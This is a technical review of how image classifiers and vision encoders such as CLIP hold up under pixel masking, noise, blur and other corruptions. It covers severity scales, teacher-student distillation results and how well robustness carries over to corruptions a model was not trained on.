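An image with 90% of its pixels missing at random still shows its rough layout. If the image is divided into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, each square keeps about 26 of its 256 pixels. If the intensities within a square have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of those 26 pixels estimates the square's true average to within about 0.02. The remaining pixels therefore determine a fairly accurate 14-by-14 thumbnail of the photograph, enough to show a dark shape against a light background. At 99% masking, each square keeps 2.6 pixels on average. About one square in thirteen keeps none, and the error in the others grows to about 0.06.

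A solid square that hides the same 90% of the image is about 212 pixels wide. It leaves a frame less than six pixels wide around the edge, and the object is usually gone. Both masks leave the same number of pixels visible, so the masking rate alone does not measure how much a classifier can still learn from the image.

Scattered masking destroys fine detail. At 90% masking, two neighbouring pixels both survive only 1% of the time, so most small edges and textures vanish, and the black pixels create false ones. A network that relies on local texture can therefore fail on an image whose coarse structure is intact.

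Removing whole patches has the opposite effect, because detail survives inside the patches that remain. At 90% removal, about 20 of the 196 squares stay complete, with the same total of 5,018 pixels. This difference matters for vision transformers, which cut the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, turn each patch into a vector and then combine the vectors. A transformer still receives some intact patches after patch removal, but pixel masking damages every patch it receives.

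In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out randomly chosen patches of ImageNet photographs. With half of the image removed, a small transformer called DeiT-S still reached about 70% accuracy, while a ResNet-50 of similar size fell to 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Since the transformer could still classify most of the images, a lack of information in them can't explain ResNet-50's failure. This result is not direct evidence about masking scattered pixels, because the transformer's advantage may come from the blacked-out patches lining up with the grid it divides images into.

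Masked autoencoders are trained to reconstruct patches removed from an image. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), He, Chen and colleagues removed 75% of the patches, passed only the rest to the encoder, and trained a second network to fill in the missing pixels. When they removed the same share in large blocks, the task became harder and the reconstructions blurrier. This agrees with the thumbnail calculation, since a network can usually infer the content of a scattered gap from its intact neighbours.

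Later occlusion tests, including Li and colleagues' "Stickers", replace the plain fill with other image content. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) included photographs of objects partly hidden behind other real objects. Transformers did only modestly worse than people overall. But when the object was visible only through gaps in something like a fence or leaves, networks lost much more accuracy than people did, especially convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. This is the natural scene most like a scattered mask, and the result suggests that people use the remaining coarse structure better than networks without special training do.

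### Missingness bias

An image classifier has no input value that means "unknown", so it processes whatever replaces a missing pixel as part of the picture. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that blacking out patches of a photograph shifted a ResNet-50's predictions towards particular classes, such as "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle", even when the patches held only background. They call this systematic effect of the replacement pixels on predictions missingness bias.

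A vision transformer can avoid this problem because it represents an image as a collection of patch vectors, each with a record of its position, so a program can leave out the missing patches instead of filling them. Jain and colleagues found much less bias when they did this. The method works only for whole patches, not for individual pixels within a patch.

Missingness bias makes any masking result harder to interpret, including ResNet-50's 0.1% above. Accuracy falls partly because information is missing and partly because the network wasn't trained on images with black squares. A simple check is to keep the mask fixed and change the fill from black to grey. The surviving pixels are the same in both versions, so a large change in accuracy must come mainly from the fill. Training on masked images, as Ravula and colleagues did, reduces the problem because the network can learn that black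 usually marks missing pixels. It may then do worse with another fill colour, even if the surviving pixels are the same.

The fill also distorts measurements of image quality. Take an image with a mean intensity of 0.45 and a mean squared intensity of 0.25. Masking 90% of its pixels with black gives a PSNR of about 6.5 dB, while filling them with the image's mean grey gives 13.7 dB. With a black fill, going from 90% to 99% masking removes nine-tenths of the remaining pixels but lowers the PSNR only from 6.5 to 6.1 dB. By this measure, both black masks are about as strong as unclipped Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.5, so PSNR is a poor way to match the strength of masks and noise.

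### Setting the severity levels

Hendrycks and Dietterich set the levels of ImageNet-C by hand. For Gaussian noise, each σ is about one and a half times the previous one, so the steps are fairly even in decibels. Other corruptions have different kinds of parameters, such as blur radius or JPEG quality, and no formula converts a blur radius into an equivalent σ. The levels 1 to 5 therefore give the intended order of the versions of one corruption but don't measure how strong each version is.

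A designer could put corruptions on a common scale using accuracy, for example by defining level 3 of each corruption as the setting that halves a reference classifier's accuracy. The levels would then be equally hard for that classifier, but not for others. If the reference classifier were bad at noise, level 3 noise would be mild, and every other network would look robust to it. Dividing by AlexNet's errors, as the mCE does, has a similar weakness. It also adjusts only the total error over five levels, so it cannot make level 3 of one corruption as hard as level 3 of another.

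People can serve as the reference instead. For example, a designer could find the noise level and the masking rate at which observers name 75% of the objects correctly. Researchers could then use those levels to test whether a network fails where people succeed, which is often what they want to know. But such experiments are slow, and the results depend on the conditions. Observers who see an image briefly, as in Geirhos and colleagues' laboratory, will tolerate less noise than observers who have longer to look.

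Research on image quality uses a different human scale, based on how degraded an image looks. Becker and colleagues compared this approach with ImageNet-C's and found that, at the same nominal level, ImageNet-C-style corruptions generally harmed an object detector more. They also show that corruptions with the same name can be graded differently. Two programs each offer five levels of "Gaussian blur", but with different parameters and visibly different results.

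### Measuring severity afterwards

Becker and colleagues propose to leave existing levels as they are and publish a measurement beside each one. For a given corruption and level, they compare every corrupted image with its clean original and average the result:

$$d_{\text{level}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}d\big(x^{(n)},\tilde{x}^{(n)}\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of images and $d$ measures the difference between two images. They use three measures: PSNR; SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure; and LPIPS, which compares a trained network's representations of the two images. A higher LPIPS means a stronger corruption.

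The measurements belong to a wider taxonomy that classifies each corruption by its main cause and its main visible effect. The cause is the stage where the damage arises: the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing and compression, or data transfer. The eleven effects include noise, blur, weather and occlusion. An out-of-focus lens, a moving camera and excessive smoothing by the camera's software all produce blur, but they have different causes and get worse in different ways, so robustness to one does not guarantee robustness to another. "Cause" here means only the origin of a corruption, and some assignments are conventions. Random pixel masking, for instance, looks like occlusion but could represent dead sensor pixels or data lost in transmission.

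The measurements show how little the level numbers have in common.

| Corruption at level 3 | PSNR (dB, lower is stronger) | LPIPS (higher is stronger) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 15.8 | 0.513 |
| Impulse noise | 15.2 | 0.491 |
| Defocus blur | 22.2 | 0.428 |
| Fog | 12.3 | 0.311 |
| JPEG compression | 26.7 | 0.286 |
| Saturation | 22.9 | 0.083 |

The two kinds of noise are closely matched, but fog has almost 28 times the squared error of JPEG compression. JPEG compression at level 3 is milder than Gaussian noise at level 1 by both PSNR and LPIPS. The strongest corruption is fog by PSNR but Gaussian noise by LPIPS.

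Some corruptions do not get steadily stronger as the severity level rises. The LPIPS for saturation changes falls from 0.187 at level 2 to 0.083 at level 3. Elastic transformation has its lowest PSNR, 12.8 dB, at level 2, and rises to 18.7 dB at level 3. The elastic result may partly reflect how PSNR is calculated, because PSNR compares pixels at the same position and so heavily penalises a small shift of the whole object. Accuracy on these corruptions could therefore rise at middle severity levels even if nothing is unusual about the classifier.

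Becker and colleagues stress that image quality is not a substitute for difficulty. Averaged over the five levels in ImageNet-C, brightness changes have a PSNR of 14.2 dB and JPEG compression 26.4 dB, so brightness changes alter the pixels far more. Yet AlexNet misclassified fewer images with altered brightness than with JPEG compression. Fog and JPEG compression both have an average LPIPS of about 0.3, but AlexNet's error was about 21 points higher on fog. The quality measurements come from COCO and the errors from ImageNet, but the difference in photographs is unlikely to account for gaps this large. A useful report would therefore give the raw parameter, a quality measurement and the accuracy of a known reference, since none of them can be worked out from the others.

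### When the strongest level is too strong

*SwordBench* measures how much of the accuracy lost to a corruption can be restored by editing the image's representation, so it needs a corruption strong enough to cause a clear loss but weak enough for the loss to be reversible. In CLIP's results, Gaussian noise visibly reduces accuracy from level 3 and shot noise from level 4. The largest drop comes at level 5, but the noise there often hides the object, so an edit could fail because nothing was left to restore. *SwordBench* therefore uses level 4.

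That reasoning is sound, but the choice of cut-off rests on how the images look. Ravula and colleagues' probe still classified most images correctly when nine-tenths of each image was black, so a picture can look nearly empty and still contain enough information for a trained network. Level 4 may also be less safe than it appears. In *SwordBench*'s main results for the encoder SigLIP, the best editing method recovered about 7% of the accuracy lost to shot noise. Training a classifier on level 4 and level 5 images would show how much of that loss any method could recover.

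## How much accuracy survives heavy noise and masking?

A specially trained network can still classify most photographs that have lost 90% of their pixels. In 2021, Ravula and colleagues reached 82.96% accuracy at this masking rate. The network they started from, CLIP's ResNet-101 encoder, reached only 14.5%, even with a linear probe trained on masked images. Newer networks have since produced partly different results.

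### Training a student to match a teacher

The original CLIP encoder, called the teacher, receives clean images and keeps its weights fixed. A copy, called the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's representations from corrupted images. This stage needs no class labels because the teacher's output is the target. The program draws a new mask or noise pattern for each image in each batch, so the student cannot memorise particular patterns. The researchers then freeze the student and train a linear probe on labelled corrupted images.

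Let $R(x)$ be the teacher's representation of a clean image $x$, and $S(A(x))$ the student's representation of its corrupted version $A(x)$. Both have length 1, so their inner product is at most 1 and equals 1 only if they are identical. Write $K(i,j)=\langle S(A(x_i)),R(x_j)\rangle$ for the similarity between corrupted image $i$ and clean image $j$. For corrupted image $i$ in a batch of $N$ images, the loss is

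$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{K(i,i)/\tau}}{e^{K(i,1)/\tau}+\dots+e^{K(i,N)/\tau}}.$$

Training lowers the average of this loss over a batch of 256 images. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.1. The fraction acts like the probability of picking the right clean original out of the batch. If a corrupted image of a hare has a similarity of 0.8 to its own original and 0.5 to each of the other 255 images, the fraction is only about 7%. If the other similarities fall to 0.2, the fraction rises to 61%, even though the similarity to the right original hasn't changed.

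Splitting the logarithm separates the two effects:

$$\ell_i=-\frac{K(i,i)}{\tau}+\log\big(e^{K(i,1)/\tau}+\dots+e^{K(i,N)/\tau}\big).$$

The first term, alignment, falls as the student's representation approaches its target. For vectors of length 1, minimising it is the same as minimising the squared distance between the two, $2-2K(i,i)$. The second term, uniformity, falls as the student's representation moves away from the clean representations in the batch, and it acts most strongly on the images that are easiest to confuse. At a temperature of 0.1, a clean image with a similarity of 0.5 has about 20 times the weight of one with a similarity of 0.2. When Ravula and colleagues compared several versions of the loss at 90% to 99% masking, alignment alone did worst.

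### When the student can recover the clean representation

In symbols, the condition for exact recovery mentioned earlier is

$$A(x_i)=A(x_j)\;\Rightarrow\;R(x_i)=R(x_j)$$

for all pairs of training images. If it holds, some function recovers every clean representation exactly, and the alignment term is lowest for that function.

The condition is weak in practice. Two real photographs almost never become identical under a random mask, but they can become so similar that no trainable network separates them reliably. The condition also covers only the training images and does not imply good results on new ones.

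The uniformity term can reward the student for moving past its target to get further away from similar images. Ravula and colleagues state that exact recovery is still optimal if the teacher's representations are already spread out as evenly as the term allows. However, their proof wrongly assumes that if turning a vector lowers its inner product with its old position by some amount, its inner product with any other vector changes by no more than that. For example, turning (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6) lowers the first inner product by 0.2 but changes the one with (0, 1) by 0.6. Their claim about exact recovery does hold if all the clean representations are equally far apart and sum to zero. But more than 126,000 images cannot be equally far apart in a representation with far fewer dimensions, so the result is better understood as motivation for the loss than as a guarantee about CLIP.

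### Results on corruptions used in training

For comparison, Ravula and colleagues started with a ResNet-101 pretrained with supervision on the full ImageNet, gave it a new final layer for 100 classes, and fine-tuned all its weights on labeled corrupted images. They trained a separate student and supervised network for each row of the table, and tested both on the type and strength of corruption used in training. The last two columns give the accuracy of linear probes trained on corrupted images, using encoders that were not trained on them. All figures are percentages, and those for masking and noise are averages over ten corruption draws.

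| Corruption | Supervised ResNet-101 | Student and probe | Student and probe, 10% of labels | Original CLIP and probe | Original ResNet-101 and probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% masking | 77.53 | 85.87 | 82.19 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| 75% masking | 75.68 | 83.99 | 80.36 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| 90% masking | 74.12 | 82.96 | 79.87 | 14.5 | 23.1 |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 82.23 | 84.46 | 80.99 | 75.2 | 74.5 |
| Noise, σ = 0.3 | 75.78 | 81.30 | 78.16 | 25.1 | 50.8 |
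| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 71.43 | 76.23 | 73.14 | 7.7 | 25.2 |
| Moderate blur | 76.40 | 83.24 | 80.94 | 51.2 | 65.8 |
| Strong blur | 68.94 | 77.80 | 74.84 | 22.3 | 45.4 |

Increasing masking from 50% to 90% removes four-fifths of the remaining pixels but lowers the student's accuracy by only 2.9 points. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers it by 8.2 points.

At a σ of 0.5, the original CLIP encoder reaches 7.7%, while the student, which has the same architecture, reaches 76.23%. The images therefore still contain enough information for much higher accuracy, and the original encoder must either lose it or represent it in a way that a linear probe cannot use. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Bao and colleagues that CLIP's representations move closer together, both within and between classes, as corruption gets stronger. This fits the explanation above because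 it leaves a linear classifier smaller differences to use.

The student also needs few labels. With labels for 10% of the images, about 12,700, it beats the supervised network trained on all the labels in seven of the eight rows, all but mild noise. The student also trains on the remaining images without their labels. This could be useful where images are plentiful and labels are expensive, as long as clean versions of the training images exist.

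### Restoring the image first

A more obvious approach is to repair the image and then give it to an ordinary classifier. Ravula and colleagues tried two restoration methods, each followed by a ResNet-101 whose final layer they had trained on clean images. They reduced noise with non-local means, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of pixels that have similar surroundings. Accuracy was 73.49% at a σ of 0.1, 56.47% at 0.3 and 27.64% at 0.5. They filled in missing pixels with Deep Decoder, which fits a small network to each damaged image separately and relies on the network's design to produce a natural-looking result. Accuracy was 23.38% at 50% masking and 20.39% at 90%.

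At a σ of 0.5, training a linear probe on noisy images gave 25.2% accuracy, and denoising was only about two points better. Inpainting did worse than training a probe on masked images at every masking rate. Its accuracy also barely changed with the number of missing pixels, so the reconstructions probably had some other defect, such as too little fine detail.

These results are weak evidence against restoration in general, because neither method learns from a collection of photographs, as modern restoration networks do, and the classifier was not trained on restored images. A more general argument for skipping restoration is that a restored image is computed from the corrupted one, so restoration adds general knowledge about images but no new information about the particular object. A classifier trained on corrupted images can learn to use the same information directly.

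*Ditch the Denoiser* (2025) combines the two approaches. It uses the DINOv2 method to train an encoder first on denoised images and then on noisy ones. The trained encoder works without a denoiser, which saves computation and reduces the risk that the denoiser's errors carry over to the classifier.

### Interpreting the lead over the supervised network

The student leads the supervised network by 8.8 points at 90% masking and by 4.8 points at a σ of 0.5. The whole procedure, including CLIP's pretraining, beat one way of fine-tuning a supervised network, but the comparison does not show how much of the lead comes from the contrastive loss. CLIP was pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, far more than ImageNet contains. The batch size was 256 for the student and 64 for the supervised network, and the learning rates differed too. The student's training also used the clean version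 of each image through the teacher, whereas the supervised network was fine-tuned only on corrupted images. Fine-tuning CLIP's own encoder on corrupted images with labels would have removed several of these differences.

Ravula and colleagues also chose the training settings by accuracy on the same validation images that they used for the final scores, which probably makes both methods' scores slightly too high. They compared settings after one epoch (one pass through the training images), and the best setting then may not be the best after 25 epochs.

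The supervised network may have been a weak baseline. A version trained on noise with σ between 0.1 and 0.3 reached only 77.92% accuracy on almost clean images (σ = 0.02). In the ImageNet-C comparison, a ResNet-101 with the same pretraining but fine-tuned on clean images scored 86.01% under brightness changes. Training on noise could explain some of the difference, but the student trained on the same range of noise scored 85.71% at σ = 0.02. The fine-tuning settings may therefore have reduced the supervised network's accuracy.

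*Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* provides a better-controlled comparison. Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos started a student and a supervised network from the same vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet without labels using a method called DINO. They trained the student to match the teacher's representation of the whole image, its representations of individual patches, and the weights that determine how much each patch contributes to the whole. They also reran the 2021 method and fine-tuned all the networks on labeled corrupted images.

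| Corruption | 2021 method, rerun (%) | Supervised transformer (%) | Student transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% masking | 86.27 | 82.90 | 85.41 |
| 90% masking | 83.92 | 78.26 | 81.94 |
| Noise, σ = 0.3 | 83.04 | 87.48 | 88.77 |
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 77.49 | 82.56 | 84.64 |

The rerun scored one to two points above the 2021 figures, which supports the original results. But at a σ of 0.5, the supervised transformer scored five points higher than the 2021 method. The teacher-student approach's advantage over supervised training in 2021 therefore depended on which supervised network it was compared with.

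When both networks start from the same weights, learning from a teacher adds 3.7 points at 90% masking and 2.1 points at a σ of 0.5. These gains are much smaller than the 2021 lead, and some of the improvement may come from the student's 25 additional epochs of training. Most of it comes from copying the representation of the whole image, since the other two levels together add less than one point.

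The 2021 method is still the best of the three under masking. This may be because scattered masking damages every patch a transformer receives, an effect that *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification* (2024) also describes. CLIP's larger training set could also explain the result, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

### Beyond the training range

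In real use, the type of corruption may be known but not its strength. Ravula and colleagues trained a student network and a supervised network on images with 50% to 95% of the pixels masked. When they tested both with 96% to 99% masked, the supervised network's accuracy collapsed.

| Masking | Supervised network (%) | Average pixels left per 16-by-16 square |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 56.80 | 10.2 |
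| 97% | 39.28 | 7.7 |
| 98% | 11.01 | 5.1 |
| 99% | 2.03 | 2.6 |

Guessing would give 1% accuracy. Ravula and colleagues report that the student's accuracy also fell but stayed higher. They show its results only as a curve, so they give no number for its lead at 99%.

The last column of the table suggests an explanation that the experiment did not test. At 95% masking, the strongest level in training, each square still has about 13 visible pixels, so its average colour is easier to estimate than at 99%. However, the number of visible pixels decreases gradually, while accuracy drops by 28 points between 97% and 98% masking.

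Low brightness may also reduce accuracy. Masked pixels are black, so an image with 99% masking is on average a fifth as bright as one with 95%, and darker than almost anything in the training set. Brightening the unmasked pixels to compensate would test this. Training a network on images with 99% masking would show how much information is left in them.

Accuracy fell less under noise than under masking. A supervised network trained with σ between 0.1 and 0.3 scored 72.34% at 0.35 and 61.13% at 0.5. A network trained at 0.5 scored 71.43% there, so about ten points of the loss came from training on weaker noise. The noise test also stayed closer to its training range. The squared error of the noise rose to 2.8 times its highest training level, whereas the number of visible pixels in the masking test fell to a fifth of its lowest training level.

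### Newer encoders without special training

Many newer encoders tolerate strong noise much better than the original CLIP ResNet-101, though some still fail. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,174 pretrained models from a public library on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise with σ between 0.2 and 0.44 only at test time. Accuracy fell from 85.84% to 76.62% for one large vision transformer and from 78.42% to 30.50% for a very small transformer. Special training is thus no longer necessary to keep most of the accuracy under strong noise, but the choice of model matters a great deal.

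CLIP models remain relatively sensitive to noise. The accuracy of a CLIP transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet fell from 85.29% to 67.06%, while that of a supervised transformer of the same size fell only from 85.10% to 74.50%. Kim and colleagues attribute this mainly to normalisation. CLIP divides pixel intensities by about 0.27, while many supervised transformers divide by 0.5. When they fine-tuned one CLIP model on photographs of pets using 0.5, its accuracy on noisy images rose from 76.3% to 87.2%.

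The theoretical explanation is less convincing than this experiment, because dividing by a smaller number amplifies the picture as much as the noise. Normalisation also cannot easily explain why the ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 withstood noise better than CLIP's in the 2021 results, since ImageNet-trained networks normally divide by an even smaller number, about 0.225.

Tests of models that combine images and text also give mixed results. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), CLIP and SigLIP stayed fairly accurate at recognising people under noise, while ALIGN, a similar model, fell almost to chance with minimal noise, despite having the best accuracy on clean images. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that such models perform well under many common corruptions but less well under noise, blur and snow.

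*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) tested a language model that receives images through a CLIP encoder. The strongest noise lowered its score on questions about images from 61.9 to 57.4. After additional training to resist corruption, the noise lowered the score from 63.5 to 60.4. These drops are small but not directly comparable to drops in classification accuracy, because a language model can sometimes guess an answer from the question alone.

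Recent masking tests mostly remove whole patches. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) removed the patches that contributed most to a network's output and still measured 60.8% accuracy on a selection of ImageNet classes with 90% of those patches gone. But masked autoencoders learn by filling in missing patches, so this network's training resembled the test. In *Growing to See* (2026), classification accuracy also held up at moderate rates of patch removal but dropped sharply at the highest. Neither result shows how a current encoder would handle 90% scattered masking without special training.

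### From mild to strong severity

Accuracy under mild corruption is a poor guide to accuracy under severe corruption. In the 2021 experiment, linear probes on the original CLIP encoder and the ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 scored 75.2% and 74.5% with noise at σ = 0.1, but at σ = 0.3 the ResNet-101 probe was twice as accurate as the CLIP probe. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern on photographs of 15 kinds of bird. CLIP and ImageNet-trained encoders started with similar accuracy, and CLIP fell further behind as the noise increased.

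Li and colleagues also trained small networks on clean and slightly noisy images of handwritten digits. For each training method, they selected the networks that did best at a σ of 0.32 and tested them at higher noise levels.

| Training method | σ = 0.32 (%) | σ = 0.40 (%) | σ = 0.48 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
| Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |

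CAD is slightly ahead of Mixup at the first level and more than ten points behind at the third. Selecting networks for their scores at 0.32 makes the later drops look somewhat larger, but both methods used the same selection. With standard training, a larger network, ResNet-50, did better, scoring 97.4%, but its accuracy still fell to 54.8% at 0.48.

A simple model shows why rankings change. Suppose that the accuracy of model $i$ falls in a straight line from its clean accuracy $p_i$, losing $\rho_i$ points per unit of noise. Two models are then equally accurate at

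$$\sigma^{*}=\frac{p_i-p_j}{\rho_i-\rho_j}.$$

Kim and colleagues tested one small transformer at two input resolutions. The 384-pixel version was more accurate on clean images (81.12% to 78.84%), but the 224-pixel version was more accurate under noise (59.22% to 56.59%). If accuracy falls in a straight line as noise increases, and the typical σ is 0.32, the middle of their noise range, the two versions would be equally accurate at a σ of about 0.15. A test at 0.1 would then favour the 384-pixel version, and a test at 0.2 would favour the 224-pixel version. The straight-line assumption works only over a limited range and would miss a collapse like the one between 97% and 98% masking.

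*COD10K-C* (2026) shows the same problem outside classification. It tests models that outline camouflaged animals and scores how well each outline overlaps the true one. Two of the models lost much of their performance between severity levels 3 and 4 of blur, so a test that stopped at level 3 would have missed the drop.

A classifier that does well on severely corrupted images may also do poorly on mildly corrupted ones. Li and colleagues found that adding very noisy digits to the training set also helped with mildly noisy ones. But when they trained on clean photographs and very dark, grainy ones, accuracy fell on slightly darkened images and even on clean ones. Ravula and colleagues' supervised network shows a smaller effect of this kind. After training with σ between 0.1 and 0.3, its accuracy fell from 80.98% at σ = 0.08 to 77.92% on the cleaner images at σ = 0.02.

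Corruptions labeled more severe sometimes reduce accuracy less. In *VLM-RobustBench*, frosted-glass blur reduced the accuracy of vision-language models most at its lowest severity level and least at its highest. Such reversals were common enough that the visual strength of a corruption did not reliably predict its difficulty. Each image had only one fixed corruption draw, so some of the smaller reversals may be due to chance.

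## Does robustness carry over to corruptions the model has not met?

Robustness carries over only partly. Training on one corruption usually helps most with similar corruptions, and it can lower accuracy on others. Ravula and colleagues trained a student encoder to reproduce CLIP's representations of clean images from corrupted versions. They found this pattern when they tested a version of the student on ImageNet-100C, the part of ImageNet-C that contains their 100 classes.

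### A student trained on noise and blur

The student trained on images that were blurred with a probability of 0.8 and, independently, had Gaussian noise added with a probability of 0.8. About 64% of the images therefore had both corruptions, 32% had one and 4% had neither. The standard deviation ranged from 1 to 5 for the blur and from 0.05 to 0.5 for the noise. The comparison network was a supervised ResNet-101 fine-tuned only on clean images. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities.

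| Corruption | Supervised, clean images (%) | Student (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 62.65 | 66.28 | +3.6 |
| Impulse noise | 51.05 | 54.11 | +3.1 |
| Pixelation | 73.06 | 75.65 | +2.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 55.83 | 56.81 | +1.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 64.31 | 62.66 | −1.7 |
| Fog | 67.56 | 54.20 | −13.4 |
| Brightness | 86.01 | 72.57 | −13.4 |
| Contrast | 58.61 | 43.69 | −14.9 |
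| Motion blur | 59.38 | 44.37 | −15.0 |
| JPEG compression | 77.75 | 61.08 | −16.7 |

The student led on only six of the 19 corruption types, and never by more than four points. Over the standard 15 types, it averaged 55.3%, compared with 62.3% for the supervised network.

Ravula and colleagues attribute the failure to the fixed teacher. The student has to match the teacher's representations, and a new type of corruption changes an image's representation so much that the student can no longer match them. They conclude that the method needs some advance knowledge of the type of corruption, and suggest fine-tuning the teacher as well.

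This could explain the losses on motion blur and JPEG compression, but not the weak result on Gaussian noise. The noise levels in ImageNet-C all lie within the student's training range. Students trained only on noise scored at least 19 points above the 56.81% here, even at a σ of 0.5, which is stronger than any level in ImageNet-C. Differences in image processing, such as clipping, may account for some of this gap. But learning to handle noise and blur together was probably much harder than learning to handle noise alone, especially since only 16% of the training images had noise without blur.

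The student also did poorly under brightness changes, the corruption that affected the supervised network least, so it had probably lost accuracy on nearly clean images too. This general loss may explain part of its deficit on the other corruptions.

The two networks differed in both training method and training images. Fine-tuning a supervised network on the same blurred and noisy images would have separated the effects of these two differences. The experiment shows that this student generalised poorly, but not that learning from a teacher generalises worse than supervised training.

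### Spatial frequency

One explanation for such trade-offs treats an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves describe gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high-frequency waves describe fine detail and sharp edges. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used the Fourier transform, which calculates the strength of each wave, to compare corruptions. For a corruption $c$ and a clean image $x$, they took the change $c(x)-x$ and measured the share of its energy at high frequencies:

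$$\frac{\|H(c(x)-x)\|^2}{\|c(x)-x\|^2}.$$

The filter $H$ keeps only the high frequencies. Gaussian noise has the same strength at every frequency, whereas natural images are strongest at low frequencies, so noise does the most damage to fine detail. Many kinds of blur also act mainly on fine detail, while fog and contrast changes act mainly on low frequencies.

Classifiers can use either coarse structure or fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. Accuracy was above 30% on images that looked like simple blobs of colour, and reached 50% on images that contained only fine detail almost invisible to people. A network trained on noisy images can learn to rely less on fine detail and more on coarse structure. It then does better on noise but may do worse when fog or low contrast affects the coarse structure.

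Yin and colleagues tested whether robustness carries over by adding one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with the same total strength, and recording the error for each frequency. A network with standard training was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training on Gaussian noise and adversarial training both made the network much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest. When they restricted random noise to the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the networks trained with those two methods. Adversarial training can also greatly reduce accuracy on real test corruptions. In an earlier experiment that Yin and colleagues cite, it lowered accuracy under the strongest contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%.

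Frequency does not fully explain whether robustness carries over to a new corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random low-frequency noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but less robust to fog. Its accuracy was 90.90% at the mildest fog level and 46.26% at the strongest, compared with 96.06% and 74.29% after standard training. A likely reason is that the fog corruption also reduces the contrast of the original picture, whereas added noise leaves that picture unchanged.

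Ravula and colleagues' results only partly fit the frequency account. The account predicts their student's losses on fog and contrast after training on noise and blur. But it does not explain why the student fell 15 points behind on motion blur, which removes fine detail as Gaussian blur does.

The trade-off may also differ between networks. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured how strongly a model's output responds to small changes at each frequency. They found that the frequencies a model is most sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture.

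### Resemblance between training and test corruptions

Many methods for improving robustness use data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. Researchers usually leave the test corruptions out of the augmentations to keep the test fair. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this precaution can fail. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different augmentations, none of which included motion blur. Geometric changes, such as shifting the image, clearly improved accuracy under motion blur, while colour changes did not. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaid shifted copies look like a blurred picture.

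To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues describe each alteration $t$ by its average effect on a network's representation:

$$r(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[g(t(x))-g(x)\big].$$

Here $g$ is an encoder trained without the alterations under study. Two alterations are similar if they move the representation in a similar direction and by a similar amount, even if their code has nothing in common. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a test corruption is then

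$$d=\min_{a}\big\|r(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[r(c)]\big\|,$$

where $a$ runs over a large sample of augmentations and $c$ over random versions of the corruption.

The formula uses the closest augmentation instead of the average one because a few training images similar to the corrupted test images can be enough to keep error low. In one experiment, Mintun and colleagues altered every training image with either impulse noise or motion blur and varied the proportions. Error on test images with impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had it. The distance between the average training alteration and the average test alteration grew steadily over the same range, so it predicted error poorly.

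They then trained networks with 512 augmentation schemes, one for every combination of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks generally made fewer errors when their training images were more similar to the corrupted ones. Brightness was an exception, possibly because the representation describes it poorly. The correlation does not prove that resemblance causes the improvement. A scheme with more alterations is more likely to include a close match, but it also gives more varied training images, which could also reduce errors. The motion-blur experiment is stronger evidence because it compares particular kinds of alteration.

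Mintun and colleagues also created ImageNet-C-bar, a test set of ten new corruption types chosen to be far from those in ImageNet-C by this kind of measurement, and a matching set for CIFAR-10. Augmentation methods designed for robustness did considerably worse on the new corruptions. Some still improved on standard training, so their earlier gains did not come entirely from the augmentations resembling the test corruptions.

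### When training on noise generalises

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) were more optimistic in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They found that networks trained with properly tuned Gaussian and speckle noise generalised surprisingly well to unseen corruptions. A ResNet-50 trained this way matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C. Training against noise distributions chosen to be as harmful as possible to the network improved the results further.

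This is consistent with the results on frequency, because average accuracy can rise even if accuracy on fog and contrast falls. Siedel and colleagues cite the 2020 work as evidence that training on noise helps mainly against high-frequency corruptions. In their own results on CIFAR-10, the benefit varies with the test set.

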